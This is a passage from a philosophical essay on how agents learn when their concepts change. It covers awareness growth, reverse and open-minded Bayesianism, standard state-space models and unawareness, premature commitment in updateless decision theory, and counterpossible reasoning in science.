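Their example closest to an ontology shift is Conway's Game of Life, played on a grid of cells that are either live or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell becomes live if exactly three are. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that reappears every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. An observer with unlimited computation can predict the grid by applying these rules, without the concept of a glider. A bounded observer does better to learn what kinds of objects there are and how they behave. It then knows that an unobstructed glider will be 100 cells further along after 400 steps, without calculating the 399 grids in between.

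This changes the kinds of things the agent uses to describe the world, even though it may have known the world's laws completely from the beginning. Every fact about gliders follows from the rules, so learning how they move is a logical discovery. It is less clear whether the concept of a glider follows from the rules. They entail that certain cells will be live at certain times, and an observer could keep deriving such facts indefinitely without ever grouping five cells together and following them across the grid. The grouping is useful because it saves computation, which depends on the observer as much as on the grid.

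How much a learner can get from data also depends on what it already has. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the measure to markets, considers a deterministic simulator that generates imaginary financial crises. A risk model can learn about crises from the simulator's output because it doesn't have the source code and must find a usable description within its own computational budget. If the model is given the code, the amount left to learn from the output "can collapse". This doesn't always happen. AlphaZero had the complete rules of its games and still had nearly everything to learn about playing them. A learner could arrive at the same description of the simulated crises by watching them without the code or by calculating from the code.

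## Hypotheses and concepts the agent never had

A Bayesian update moves credence among the possibilities already on an agent's list, and deduction works out how they are logically related. Awareness growth changes the list itself, so the agent needs some other way to assign a credence to the new hypothesis and to decide whether to revise its credences in the old ones.

### Splitting a possibility and adding one

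Steele and Stefánsson's *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* distinguishes two ways an agent's list of possibilities can change. A refinement splits an old possibility into finer ones. An expansion adds a possibility incompatible with all the old ones, so the agent discovers that its list was incomplete.

The diamond agent goes through a refinement when it first hears about neutrons. It used to ask only whether a stone was a carbon lattice, and now it can also ask which isotopes the lattice contains. It would go through an expansion if it thought a clear stone had to be either diamond or glass, and a jeweller then mentioned moissanite, a clear crystal of silicon and carbon sold as a diamond substitute.

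Steele and Stefánsson define refinement and expansion precisely using basic propositions, which are simple statements without "and", "or" or "not". A possibility specifies which basic propositions are true, and the agent's list contains every possibility it considers consistent. Both refinement and expansion make the list longer. In a refinement, at least some possibilities also include more true basic propositions than before, as when "diamond" becomes "diamond and carbon-14". In an expansion, no possibility does, as when "moissanite" is added to "diamond" and "glass".

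In *Reverse Bayesianism*, the economists Karni and Vierø (2013) draw much the same distinction using acts and consequences. They define a state of the world by the consequence each available act would have, so two acts and two consequences give four states. Discovering a third consequence is an expansion, because there are now nine states, including the original four. Discovering a third act instead splits each of the original four states in two, giving eight. Syphilis was a new consequence for Europeans after the voyages to the New World. The first artificial nuclear chain reaction was a new act, since people already knew about consequences such as electricity and explosions.

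### Keeping the old ratios

Karni and Vierø propose that when awareness grows, the old possibilities should keep their probability ratios. If $A$ and $B$ are incompatible possibilities that the agent already had, then

$$\frac{Cr_{new}(A)}{Cr_{new}(B)} = \frac{Cr_{old}(A)}{Cr_{old}(B)}$$

Under "reverse Bayesianism", an agent that becomes aware of a new possibility keeps the ratios between its credences in the old ones. Suppose the agent gives a credence of 0.6 to diamond and 0.4 to glass, then hears of moissanite and gives it 0.2. The remaining 0.8 is split in the old ratio, so diamond gets 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 and glass gets 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. Diamond is still one and a half times as probable as glass. The rule gets its name because conditionalization reverses the change, returning the agent to 0.6 and 0.4 if a later test rules out moissanite. In a refinement, where an old possibility is divided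 into more specific ones, the old possibility keeps its credence. An agent that learns of carbon isotopes therefore divides its 0.6 for diamond among the isotopes the diamond could be made of.

The rule follows from three assumptions about the agent's preferences. The agent maximizes expected utility at each level of awareness. Hearing of a new possibility doesn't change how it ranks lotteries with known odds. If two bets pay different amounts only in the old states, hearing of a new state doesn't change which bet it prefers. Such an agent has to keep the old ratios, because otherwise it would reverse its preference between some pair of bets on diamond and glass.

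Nothing in the theory implies that moissanite should get 0.2. Karni and Vierø acknowledge this, and reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't explain where an agent's first credences come from either. That's fair, but an agent that only conditionalizes has to choose a prior just once, while one whose awareness keeps growing has to choose another each time it grows.

### Films, tenants and coins

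The rule goes wrong if the new idea is itself relevant to the old comparison. Steele and Stefánsson imagine someone who wonders whether tonight's foreign film is a thriller or a comedy. She then realizes that the difficulty of the language will affect how much she enjoys it, which she had never considered. The cinema's owner is simple-minded, so she expects easy language, and she associates easy language with thrillers. Suppose she began with a credence of 0.5 in each genre. If she now gives easy language a credence of 0.8, and thinks a thriller has a chance of 0.7 given easy language and 0.3 given difficult language, her credence in a thriller becomes

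$$0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.62$$

She has only refined her possibilities, yet the ratio of thrillers to comedies has gone from 1 to about 1.6. This seems perfectly reasonable.

Expansions can have the same effect. A man sees his partner enter his best friend's house when she had said she was working late, and concludes that they are having an affair. Someone suggests that they might be planning his surprise party. He had never thought of that, and the new possibility makes an affair less probable relative to an ordinary friendship.

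A defender of reverse Bayesianism could say that "they are having an affair" expresses a different proposition once the man has thought of surprise parties, so the rule doesn't apply to it. But the same reply could be made to any counterexample, and if no proposition stays the same when awareness changes, the rule never applies.

Another reply is that the woman in the film case already knew the owner was simple-minded, so perhaps she should have expected a thriller all along and has only corrected some sloppy reasoning. If so, she made a logical discovery. Steele and Stefánsson answer that she had most of what she needed for the inference but lacked the idea that a film's language can be easy or difficult, which her new awareness supplied. This seems right about the case as they describe it. But a second woman could have had the idea and not applied it to this cinema. The two would finish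 with the same credences, and might even describe their reasoning in the same words.

Steele and Stefánsson reject an alternative account that splits the episode into two stages, in which the woman first becomes aware of language difficulty and keeps her old ratios, then learns something that changes them. They object that nothing happens at the second stage to explain why she would learn anything then.

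Mahtani's *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes* (2021) gives two cases that are harder to explain away. In the first, you are staying in a flat with Bob, who is a tenant, and his landlord. You hear someone singing in the shower, and you assign a credence of 0.5 to its being the landlord and 0.5 to its being Bob. As far as you know, "the singer is Bob" and "the singer is a tenant" are equivalent. Then it occurs to you that there might be another tenant.

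In the second case, someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin. You think the tails side always shows a lion, so you assign probability 0.5 to each of heads, tails and a lion. Then you learn that some ten-pence coins have Stonehenge on the tails side.

If all the old ratios stay the same, "Bob" and "a tenant" must remain equally probable, which leaves no probability for the other tenant. Stonehenge gets zero for the same reason. In an earlier draft of their paper, Steele and Stefánsson suggested limiting the rule to comparisons that the new idea doesn't affect. Under that version, the landlord and Bob keep their ratio, and so do heads and the lion. If each new possibility gets 0.2, the credences are as follows.

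| Old possibility | Old possibility | New possibility | Total for the broader category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord 0.4 | Bob 0.4 | Other tenant 0.2 | A tenant 0.6 |
| Heads 0.4 | Lion 0.4 | Stonehenge 0.2 | Tails 0.6 |

The first row is sensible, since an extra tenant makes it more likely that a tenant is singing. The second is absurd, because a fair coin doesn't become more likely to land tails when you find out about a new engraving. Heads should stay at 0.5, and the 0.2 for Stonehenge should come out of the credence in the lion. But the old credences had the same structure in both cases, so no rule that uses only those credences can give the right answer in both.

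Mahtani concludes that you had attitudes to the other tenant and to Stonehenge before you thought of them. You would be mildly surprised to discover another tenant on your first visit to what looked like shared accommodation, but astonished if you had stayed in the flat many times and knew both men well. She takes this difference to show that you already had a disposition, which might even count as a credence. If it does, and you think of the other tenant because the voice sounds unfamiliar, ordinary conditionalization can explain your new opinion.

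Mahtani's claim would reclassify many everyday examples of awareness growth as Bayesian updates on hypotheses the agent hadn't consciously considered. But Mahtani doesn't extend it to radically new concepts, which matter most for ontology shifts. A chemist who knew nothing of atomic structure may have had dispositions that amounted to an opinion about an unseen tenant, but it's hard to see which dispositions could have amounted to an opinion about neutrons.

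### Leaving room for something else

An agent can prepare for new hypotheses by including a catch-all, "something else", on its list. The philosopher Abner Shimony recommended this in 1970, and thought that scientists should not give the catch-all a numerical probability. A new theory would take its credence from the catch-all, without changing the ratios among the old theories' credences.

Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, developed this into what they call open-minded Bayesianism. Their example is a food inspector who tests five dishes from a restaurant for salmonella. She thinks each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes the proper precautions, and a 20% chance if it doesn't. All five tests are positive, which has a probability of $0.01^5$, or $10^{-10}$, for a careful kitchen and $0.2^5$, or 0.00032, for a careless one. If she began with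 equal credences, she should now be almost certain that the kitchen is careless. Instead, the result makes her think of a third hypothesis, that her test strips are contaminated and always come out positive.

In one version of the theory, which Wenmackers and Romeijn call vocal, the catch-all has a prior $\tau$ somewhere between 0 and 1. The inspector never says what $\tau$ is. Her credences in the two listed hypotheses must add up to $1-\tau$, so she can't state them either, but she can still say that one is three million times as probable as the other, because $\tau$ cancels out. When she thinks of contaminated strips, she divides the catch-all's prior into a part for the new hypothesis and a smaller catch-all:

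$$\tau_{old} = Cr(\text{contaminated strips}) + \tau_{new}$$

In the silent version, the agent gives the catch-all no prior and makes every credence conditional on one of her listed hypotheses being true. Wenmackers and Romeijn recommend using the silent version most of the time and switching to the vocal one whenever a new hypothesis turns up.

The inspector then works out what she should have thought if she had considered contamination from the start. Contaminated strips make five positive tests certain, so if all three hypotheses have equal priors, contamination ends up 3,125 times (1/0.00032) as probable as a careless kitchen. Old evidence can thus support a hypothesis that she invented to explain it.

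But that conclusion depends on the equal priors. Suppose she thinks instead that only one batch of strips in 10,000 is contaminated, and divides the rest equally between the two kinds of kitchen. The odds of contamination to carelessness are then 0.0001 to 0.49995 × 0.00032, or about 0.6 to 1, and she should still blame the kitchen. Wenmackers and Romeijn suggest setting the prior from known contamination rates. That would work for test strips, which have a track record, but there are no statistics on how often proposals for replacing Newton's theory turn out to be true.

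Giving new hypotheses credit for old evidence causes another problem. Suppose a coin is fair, and each morning somebody proposes a new hypothesis that the exact sequence of tosses so far was inevitable. After ten tosses, the newest hypothesis makes the data 1,024 times as probable as the fair-coin hypothesis does. The next few tosses will probably refute it, but by then somebody will have proposed another. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that an agent following Wenmackers and Romeijn's rules can lose the usual Bayesian guarantee that its predictions eventually match those of the true hypothesis. The paper restores a version of the guarantee by giving each new hypothesis the same likelihood on past data as the agent's own earlier predictions. This stops new hypotheses from gaining credence by being fitted to past data, but it also removes most of the support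 that contaminated strips got from the five positive tests.

Steele and Stefánsson doubt that an agent can understand a catch-all hypothesis such as "none of the above". It makes sense if she knows the full range of alternatives, but by assumption she can't describe some of them. They concede that the objection may prove too much, because people have opinions about plenty of vague propositions. Still, they see no reason why every rational agent must have a catch-all.

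An agent may well expect to discover something it can't describe. Karni and Vierø (2016) model agents that have a credence that some unknown consequence will turn up and assign it a utility in advance. With this catch-all, an agent can plan for a surprise but can't predict that it will be a nucleus.

### Why an ordinary set of states leaves no room for unawareness

Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, showed that one large set of states cannot represent an agent who is unaware of some of the distinctions between states, if unawareness has some properties that seem natural. Under those assumptions, merging such an agent's models into one set of states, as de Blanc does, would not remove the need for special rules.

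In a standard model there is a set $S$ of all states, and an event is any subset of it. The event that a stone is moissanite, for example, is the set of states in which it is. Let $K(E)$ be the set of states in which the agent knows that $E$ has happened, and $U(E)$ the set in which she is unaware of $E$. The symbol $\neg$ stands for all the other states. The assumptions are:

- If she is unaware of $E$, she doesn't know $E$, and doesn't know that she doesn't know it.
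- She never knows that she is unaware of a particular event, so $K(U(E))$ is empty.
- If she is unaware of $E$, she is also unaware that she is unaware of it, so $U(E) \subseteq U(U(E))$.
- She always knows the event $S$, which happens in every state. This is called necessitation.

Suppose that she is unaware of $E$. By the third assumption, she is unaware of $U(E)$, so by the first, she doesn't know that she doesn't know $U(E)$. But she never knows $U(E)$, so "she doesn't know $U(E)$" is true in every state and is therefore the same event as $S$. It follows that she doesn't know $S$, which contradicts necessitation. In symbols,

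$$U(E) \subseteq U(U(E)) \subseteq \neg K(\neg K(U(E))) = \neg K(S) = \varnothing$$

So there is no state in which she is unaware of anything.

Dropping necessitation isn't enough if she still knows whatever follows from anything she knows. Every event implies $S$, so if she knew any event, she would know $S$, and the argument above showed that she doesn't. An agent like this who is unaware of one thing must therefore know nothing, which means that even this fairly mild form of logical omniscience doesn't fit well with unawareness.

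Necessitation treats "the stone is glass or it isn't" and "the stone is moissanite or it isn't" as the same event, because both are true in every state and a set of states doesn't record the words or concepts used to pick it out. But someone who has never heard of moissanite surely knows the first, and it is odd to say that she knows the second.

Several papers offer ways around the result. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, replaces necessitation with a revised version that allows for unawareness. *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (2024) uses partial states and shows that slightly weakening one of the original assumptions is enough to avoid the conclusion. Fritz and Lederman (2015), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, deny that the theorem shows what people take it to show. They distinguish three notions of awareness and argue that standard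 models may fail for one, but that there is no reason to think they fail for the other two.

The result shows that anyone who describes an agent using a single set of states has to give up something to represent the difference between never having thought of moissanite and being unsure about it. It doesn't prove that awareness growth is a separate kind of learning.

*Unawareness of Theorems* follows a different approach, in which agents have several state spaces, some richer than others. It uses this approach to study otherwise rational people who make mistakes because they are unaware of a theorem. Someone who has never thought of Pythagoras's theorem has no credence in it, even though it follows from axioms she accepts. When she discovers it, her awareness grows and she also makes a logical discovery, so the two classes overlap even for a single proposition.

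### Whether a universal prior already contains the idea

If every new hypothesis was implicit in a universal prior all along, as the argument about bounded agents claimed, then finding one is only a computation, and awareness growth isn't a separate class. But being able to generate a hypothesis is different from having a credence in it, and the difference affects what an agent does before it discovers anything. Take the earlier example, in which the old model needs 10 bits, the new one needs 14, and they give the next observation probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8. The Solomonoff agent starts with odds of 16 to 1 for the old model, so it gives the observation a probability of

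$$\frac{16 \times 0.5 + 1 \times 0.8}{17} \approx 0.518$$

A bounded agent that has run only the 10-bit program gives the observation a probability of 0.5. It could easily generate the new model, since there are only 16,384 strings of 14 bits, but it hasn't, so the model has no effect on its bets. The Solomonoff agent would buy a 51p ticket that pays £1 if the observation occurs, and the bounded agent wouldn't.

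An agent can also have credence in hypotheses it cannot generate. A person might bet that physicists will replace their present theory within fifty years without having any idea what the new theory will say. The catch-all and Mahtani's dispositions are both examples of this.

Calling the new model "implicit" is accurate for an agent whose behaviour already gave it some weight, but misleading for one that merely could have written it down. The second agent can find the model by computation, without any new observation. When a 14-bit program appears on its list, the agent has proved only that the program exists. It can now ask whether the program describes its surroundings, but the proof doesn't settle that.

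A universal prior helps settle what probability to give a new hypothesis, which reverse Bayesianism and open-minded Bayesianism leave open. If the bounded agent has already decided to weight hypotheses by length, it can give the new model a prior of 1/17 as soon as it finds it. The number follows from a rule the agent already accepts, so this part of its learning is a logical discovery. Most scientists have no such rule and wouldn't know how many bits a theory takes. Even an agent that has one can't apply it to a theory until something has produced the theory.

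Wenmackers and Romeijn raise a more general doubt. Treating every change of belief as conditionalization requires specifying at the start a domain that includes all theories, even those nobody has developed. Programs provide one such domain, but using it requires assuming that every future theory will amount to a computable pattern of observations.

### Commitments made too early

The distinction between learning a fact and thinking of a new possibility matters in practice for agents that commit to plans. *Open-minded updatelessness* considers agents like the ones Soto discussed, which keep to the plan that looked best by their original credences. It discusses the risk that early AI systems might commit this way before they have thought of everything relevant. The post proposes that such an agent should keep ignoring its observations but revise its original credences whenever it thinks of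 new possibilities. It should then follow the plan it ought to have chosen at the start, given the possibilities it now knows of.

The post's example is a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Alice's opponent can predict what she will do. She expects him to swerve if he predicts that she will keep going, so it seems best for her to commit to keep going. Then she sees him keep going, and it occurs to her for the first time that some opponents never swerve.

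Suppose winning is worth 1, losing is worth −1 and a crash is worth −10. Let $p$ be the prior that Alice now thinks she should have given to an opponent who never swerves. Committing to keep going has an expected utility of $(1-p) - 10p$, or $1-11p$, while swerving whenever he keeps going gives −1. She should keep going if $p$ is below 2/11 and swerve if it is higher. If she gives the two types of opponent equal credence, she swerves. As with the food inspector, her choice depends on a prior that she has to choose after the fact, and the post treats the method for choosing it as an input.

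An ordinary opponent could exploit this. If he predicts that Alice will swerve once she thinks of crazy drivers, he can keep going just to make her think of them. The post accepts this risk because she would have wanted to know about such drivers before making her commitment.

Seeing the other car keep going gave Alice both a new idea, which she is supposed to use, and evidence about her opponent, which she is supposed to ignore. The post models awareness this way but sets logical uncertainty aside as a separate issue. One commenter doubted that empirical and a priori evidence are distinct enough for anyone to remove one and keep the other. A reply in the same discussion describes an agent that becomes aware of a mathematical statement at the same moment it learns a proof. To follow the proposal, the agent would have to work out what credence it should have given the statement before seeing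 the proof, and nobody has a good theory of how to do that.

### From Newton's gravity to Einstein's, step by step

Each step in the move to general relativity involved more than one kind of change. Formulating the theory was mainly awareness growth, deriving Mercury's orbit was mainly a logical discovery, and observing the 1919 eclipse led mainly to a Bayesian update.

Einstein took about eight years, from 1907 to 1915, to formulate general relativity. In 1912 his friend Marcel Grossmann told him about the geometry of curved spaces, which Bernhard Riemann had developed in the 1850s, so that part of his new awareness came through conversation. He also tested candidate equations by calculation, checking, for instance, that they agreed with Newton's theory where gravity is weak. Much of the work was therefore deduction, which eliminated candidates but didn't supply them.

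The steps also overlapped in time, because Einstein derived the consequence before he had the whole theory. He presented the Mercury calculation on 18 November 1915, a week before the final equations. The last change affected the equations only where matter is present, so his result for the empty space around the Sun still held.

The eclipse seems the clearest case of ordinary conditionalizing because the astronomers had listed the possible results in advance, but their awareness may still have grown during the observation. They expected starlight passing the edge of the Sun to bend by 0, 0.87 or 1.75 arcseconds. The second figure comes from Newton's theory and the third from general relativity. The better of two telescopes at Sobral in Brazil gave 1.98, and the one on the island of Príncipe gave 1.61. The other telescope at Sobral gave about 0.93, close to the Newtonian figure. The astronomers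 discounted that result because the star images were out of focus, and they suspected that the Sun had heated and distorted a mirror. If they had allowed for that possibility beforehand, they only had to conditionalize. But if they first thought of it when they saw the plates, their awareness grew during the observation, as the food inspector's did.

The same discovery can also fall into different classes depending on which proposition we ask about. Karni and Vierø discuss the finding that light from a fast-moving flashlight travels no faster than other light. They don't count this as awareness growth, because Newtonian physicists could imagine light reaching a target at its usual speed but thought it impossible in this case. Steele and Stefánsson use nearly the same episode as an example of awareness growth, because those physicists had never considered special relativity. Both seem right,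 because the measurement was conceivable and the theory that explained it was new.

So the classification applies at best to a single step in one person's thinking about one proposition, not to a whole shift. Even then, some steps can't be divided into separate kinds of change. Mahtani points out that thinking of another tenant simultaneously splits the possibility that a tenant is singing and adds an alternative to the landlord and Bob, and that no sequence of separate refinements and expansions can reproduce this.

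Suppose someone first read about general relativity in a newspaper report of the eclipse results. She had no opinion about the theory before reading the report and gave it a credence of 0.7 afterwards. The results raised her credence by 0.6 if she would have given the theory 0.1 on hearing of it without them, but by only 0.1 if she would have given it 0.6. She never had either credence, and unless she had a settled way of judging new theories, there may be no fact about which she would have had.

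## Reasoning about a world model that has turned out to be impossible

In 1774 Benjamin Franklin described how a teaspoon of oil spread across about half an acre of a pond in London. Suppose a woman who has read his account believes that matter is continuous, so that oil can get thinner without limit. She tries to calm a lake of one square kilometre with a single teaspoon. She fails, because a teaspoon's 5 millilitres or so would have to form a film 5 trillionths of a metre thick, about a twentieth of the width of a hydrogen atom. After learning about atoms, she might still say in her defence, "Had matter been continuous, the oil would have covered the lake."

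Her sentence is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if something false had been true. If she gave up her model because she measured the film and saw it stop spreading, the sentence is about a possible world where matter is continuous and oil behaves as she expected. If she gave it up because somebody proved that the model contradicts itself, no possible world fits the model, and the sentence is a counterlogical, a conditional whose "if" clause is logically or mathematically impossible.

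In 1638, Galileo thought he had used logic alone to refute the Aristotelian theory that heavier stones fall faster. If we tie a light stone to a heavy one, the slower stone should hold the faster one back, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair weighs more than the heavy stone, so it should also fall faster. This contradiction depends on the assumption that the slower stone holds the faster one back, and an Aristotelian could drop that assumption and keep the rest of the theory. "Had heavier stones fallen faster" may therefore describe a possible world even if no world fits everything the Aristotelian believed. Similarly, the woman's sentence is a counterlogical only if the contradiction lies in continuity itself, or if she uses "matter is continuous" as shorthand for her whole theory.

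An experiment can also leave an agent with an impossible supposition. If Kripke is right that water is H₂O in every possible world that contains it, "had water been continuous" describes no possible world, although nobody could derive a contradiction from it without knowing some chemistry. Philosophers call such a supposition metaphysically impossible, and any counterfactual with an impossible "if" clause a counterpossible. "Had matter been continuous" might be metaphysically impossible too. Wilson (2021) discusses in *Counterpossible Reasoning in Physics* how the metaphysical possibility of a different fundamental physics depends on whether the laws of nature are necessary.

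### Why every counterlogical comes out true

The standard account of counterfactuals comes from Stalnaker (1968) and David Lewis (1973). It says that "if $A$ had been true, $C$ would have been true" is true if, of the possible worlds where $A$ is true, $C$ is true in all those most similar to our own. The most similar worlds with continuous matter presumably contain the same lake and teaspoon, and the woman is right if the oil covers the lake in all of them.

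There are no possible worlds where a contradictory supposition is true, so "$C$ is true in all of them" is vacuously true, just as "all the unicorns in this field are white" is true of a field without unicorns. "The oil would have covered the lake" is therefore true, but so is "the oil would have stopped at the jetty". Stalnaker's version gets the same result by assigning impossible suppositions to a single absurd world where every sentence is true. The same holds for metaphysically impossible suppositions, because the account uses only metaphysically possible worlds.

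Conditional credence might seem a better tool, since someone choosing an act only needs the probability that it works given the model. But if $M$ is the old model and the woman is now certain that it is wrong, then

$$Cr(\text{oil covers the lake} \mid M) = \frac{Cr(\text{oil covers the lake and } M)}{Cr(M)} = \frac{0}{0}$$

which has no value. This happens whether evidence or a proof refuted the model. The difference is that if evidence refuted it, she can go back to the credences she had before that evidence, even if she is logically omniscient. A logically omniscient agent never gave a contradictory model any credence, so it has nothing to go back to.

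Stalnaker proposed in 1970 stipulating that everything has a probability of 1 given an impossibility. The woman could then be certain, given her model, both that the oil covers the lake and that it doesn't, so these probabilities are useless for comparing acts.

An agent can reason sensibly about a model that happens to be impossible, as long as it hasn't found that out. Bounded agents often give positive credence to impossible propositions, and LessWrong's entry on logical uncertainty describes an argument that this should lead them to make absurd bets. The googolth digit of pi is either even or odd, and one of these is impossible. In classical logic anything follows from an impossibility, including that the agent will win \$1 billion. If the agent gives the impossible parity a credence of 0.5, it should apparently value a bet on the digit at \$500 million. But until it knows which parity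 is impossible, it can't derive the win from either. Once it has a proof, its credence in the impossible parity drops to 0, and the expected winnings disappear.

### Accepting triviality

Timothy Williamson, the best-known defender of the standard account, accepts that all counterpossibles are true. He compares people who resist this with the logicians who refused for centuries to count "all unicorns are white" as true when there are no unicorns. He thinks we mistakenly judge some counterpossibles false because we rely on a rule of thumb. If we would accept $C$ on supposing $A$, we accept "if $A$, then $C$" and reject "if $A$, then not-$C$". The rule works well for ordinary suppositions but fails for impossible ones, where both conditionals are true.

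In *Williamson on Counterpossibles*, Berto, French and colleagues (2017) defend the common-sense view that some counterpossibles are true and others false. Dohrn, in *The Counterpossibles of Science Versus the Science of Counterpossibles*, cites their counterexample to the rule of thumb. "If it were raining and not raining, it would be raining" and "If it were raining and not raining, it would not be raining" both seem true, but anyone who followed the rule and accepted one would reject the other.

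A trivially true conditional can still be informative. Dohrn, who takes no side on the semantic question, suggests that we accept certain counterpossibles because we know an argument from the supposition to the conclusion that works whether or not the supposition is possible. For example, "If the square root of 2 were a fraction, it could be written as $n/m$ with whole numbers $n$ and $m$" is a useful step in the proof that the square root of 2 isn't a fraction.

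This makes Williamson's position easier for mathematicians to accept than for our planner. She can't choose an act by whether a counterlogical is true, so she has to look at the arguments that lead from her old model to each outcome. If the model was contradictory, she can construct a classically valid argument from it for every outcome, so she needs some reason to trust one argument over another.

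### Worlds where impossible things happen

Daniel Nolan keeps Lewis's account but adds impossible worlds. As *Counterpossibles, Consequence and Context* presents the view, any combination of propositions that can't all be true together has an impossible world where exactly those propositions are true. A counterlogical is true if its conclusion holds in the closest worlds, possible or impossible, where its supposition holds. In some impossible worlds the woman's contradictory theory is true and the oil turns into a swan, but those worlds are too unlike ours to matter.

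One drawback of using impossible worlds is that a valid argument from $A$ to $C$ no longer guarantees that "if $A$ had been true, $C$ would have been true", because $A$ can be true in an impossible world where $C$ is not. Impossible worlds have to allow this, since otherwise a contradictory supposition would again imply everything.

The other drawback is that the truth of a conditional depends heavily on context. Nolan's example is the proverb "If wishes were horses, beggars would ride". It sounds right if we keep in mind that wishing is easy. But if we think about how expensive horses are, it sounds better to say that beggars couldn't afford wishes. The facts are the same in both conversations, but different similarities to the actual world matter. Nolan also describes a "logic classroom" context, in which nearly every valid argument does correspond to a true conditional.

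For an agent with a contradictory old model, the choice of context largely determines the answer. The oil covers the lake if the woman keeps fixed the parts of her theory that describe how liquids spread, but not if she instead keeps fixed a part that implies a limit to how thin the oil can get. In the logic classroom, the oil both covers the lake and doesn't. Impossible worlds therefore let her say that some answers are better than others, but she still has to decide which features of the old model to preserve, based on her purpose in asking.

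### Going back to the old credences

The agent can also answer from the credences it held before the refutation. Suppose the woman gave her model a credence of 0.3 and gave "the model is right and the oil covers the lake" a credence of 0.27. Her credence that the plan would work, given the model, was then 0.27/0.3, or 0.9. She can store that number and use it after both credences have dropped to zero.

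Dohrn proposes something similar for conditionals about superseded theories. In the Stern–Gerlach experiment of 1922, a beam of silver atoms split in two in an uneven magnetic field, because of a property that physicists later called spin. A teacher might say that if classical mechanics had been true of atoms, the experiment would have found no such abnormality. On Dohrn's reading, she means what an earlier physicist would have meant by "If classical mechanics is right about atoms, this experiment will find no abnormality". That physicist had not yet ruled the theory out, so it doesn't matter that the theory was impossible. Williamson doubts that counterfactuals have a separate reading of this kind, but an agent can consult its old credences whatever the English sentence means.

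It is hard to choose which moment to go back to. Suppose one derivation from the woman's theory shows that the oil covers the lake and another shows that it doesn't, so the theory is contradictory. If she completes the first derivation on Monday and the second on Tuesday, her conditional credence just before the refutation is 1, but if she does them in the opposite order, it is 0. On Sunday it was 0.9, but only because she had not yet done either derivation. This problem doesn't arise when evidence refutes a consistent model, because the model's consequences are the same whenever she works them out.

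Her old credences may also leave out useful things she has learned since, such as the size of the lake. If evidence refuted the model, she can add this information by conditionalizing her old credences on it. She can do the same for a contradictory model if her old credences covered the new information, but she has to avoid repeating the calculations that refuted the model.

### Suppositions from computer science and physics

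Several philosophers have looked for false counterpossibles in science, because a theory that makes all of them true might then conflict with successful scientific practice. Jenny (2018), in *Counterpossibles in Science*, draws his examples from the theory of relative computability, which studies which problems a machine could solve if it could solve some other problem. The validity problem is to decide whether any given sentence of first-order logic is a logical truth, and the halting problem is to decide whether any given program will eventually stop. Alonzo Church and Turing proved in 1936 that no Turing machine can solve the validity problem. Jenny compares two conditionals:

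- If an algorithm could decide the validity problem, one could also decide the halting problem.
- If an algorithm could decide the validity problem, one could also decide which sentences of arithmetic are true.

He counts the first as true and the second as false. Computer scientists establish such results by imagining a machine with an "oracle", a storage device that contains the answers to one problem. With an oracle for validity, a machine can answer any halting question but can't work out every truth of arithmetic. If all counterpossibles were true, the second conditional would be true too, and the distinction the theory is about would be lost.

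One could avoid the impossible supposition by asking only what a machine could calculate if somebody gave it the answers. Jenny admits that this gives the right results, but he argues that textbooks use conditionals with impossible suppositions to explain the idea of reducing one problem to another. Dohrn thinks readers need only the intuition that one conditional is right and the other wrong, which they can have even if both are trivially true. That seems adequate for learning the theory, which oracle machines then make precise.

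Whether Jenny's supposition is logically impossible depends on what "algorithm" means. If it means "program for a Turing machine", the supposition contradicts a theorem. But in *Counterfactuals in relative computability theory*, Jenny (2016) explains that he is supposing that the Church–Turing thesis is false, so that some algorithms do what no Turing machine can. He isn't supposing that a Turing machine decides the validity problem. He argues that the thesis is metaphysically necessary, partly because algorithms are abstract objects that exist either in every possible world or in none. Dohrn, by contrast, describes the supposition as contrary to a mathematical or logical truth.

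Jenny interprets his semantics as not requiring contradictory worlds. Each of his "worlds" is a collection of problems that count as solvable in it. If a problem is in the collection, so is every problem that reduces to it. The closest worlds where validity is solvable include the halting problem but not arithmetical truth. This gives a precise measure of closeness, which Nolan's account lacks, but only for questions about computability. Every conditional that supposes a contradiction is still true on this semantics.

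Peter Tan argued in 2019 that other sciences also rely on counterpossibles. One of his examples is that diamond would conduct electricity better if it had no covalent bonds, which he takes to explain why it conducts badly. He calls the supposition contradictory. Dohrn replies that the contradiction isn't a priori, because it appears only when we replace "diamond" with an account of what diamond consists of. So the supposition is metaphysically but not logically impossible. Dohrn also suggests supposing instead that something had broken the bonds in the matter that is actually diamond, which is apparently possible.

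Tan's example about water is closer to the woman's theory of oil. Scientists model water as a continuous fluid and compare two versions with different viscosities. Tan claims that if water were continuous, its waves would behave as the more accurate version predicts, not as the other does. Water can't be continuous if it is necessarily H₂O, but the equations for a continuous fluid needn't contradict each other. Dohrn suggests that scientists could instead compare real water with an imaginary fluid. Biologists also treat a population of rabbits as a continuous quantity, though rabbits only come in whole numbers. In *Counterpossibles in Science*, a survey of biologists, McCloone, Grützner and Stuart (2022) discuss the claim that if a rabbit population were continuous, it would eventually reach the number its habitat can support, and the claim that it would die out. The first seems true and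 the second false, but the supposition that the population is continuous isn't contradictory either.

Tan's best candidate for a contradictory supposition is Niels Bohr's 1913 theory of the atom. It implied that the electron in an unexcited hydrogen atom has one unit of orbital angular momentum, but the correct value is zero. Tan presents this as an argument from a counterpossible: if the theory had been true, physicists would have found one unit, but they didn't, so the theory is false. Dohrn points out that the argument works just as well if its first premise is trivially true. Some philosophers have called the theory inconsistent because Bohr used classical physics to describe the electron's orbit but rejected its implication that an orbiting electron radiates. Others reply that Bohr applied classical physics only to some questions, so the theory is consistent. Even if it was inconsistent,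 physicists got definite predictions from it because they knew which parts to use for each calculation.

These examples give some reason to doubt that all metaphysically impossible suppositions are trivial. They help little with logically impossible suppositions, because nearly all the suppositions in the examples are logically consistent.

### The coin and the digit of pi

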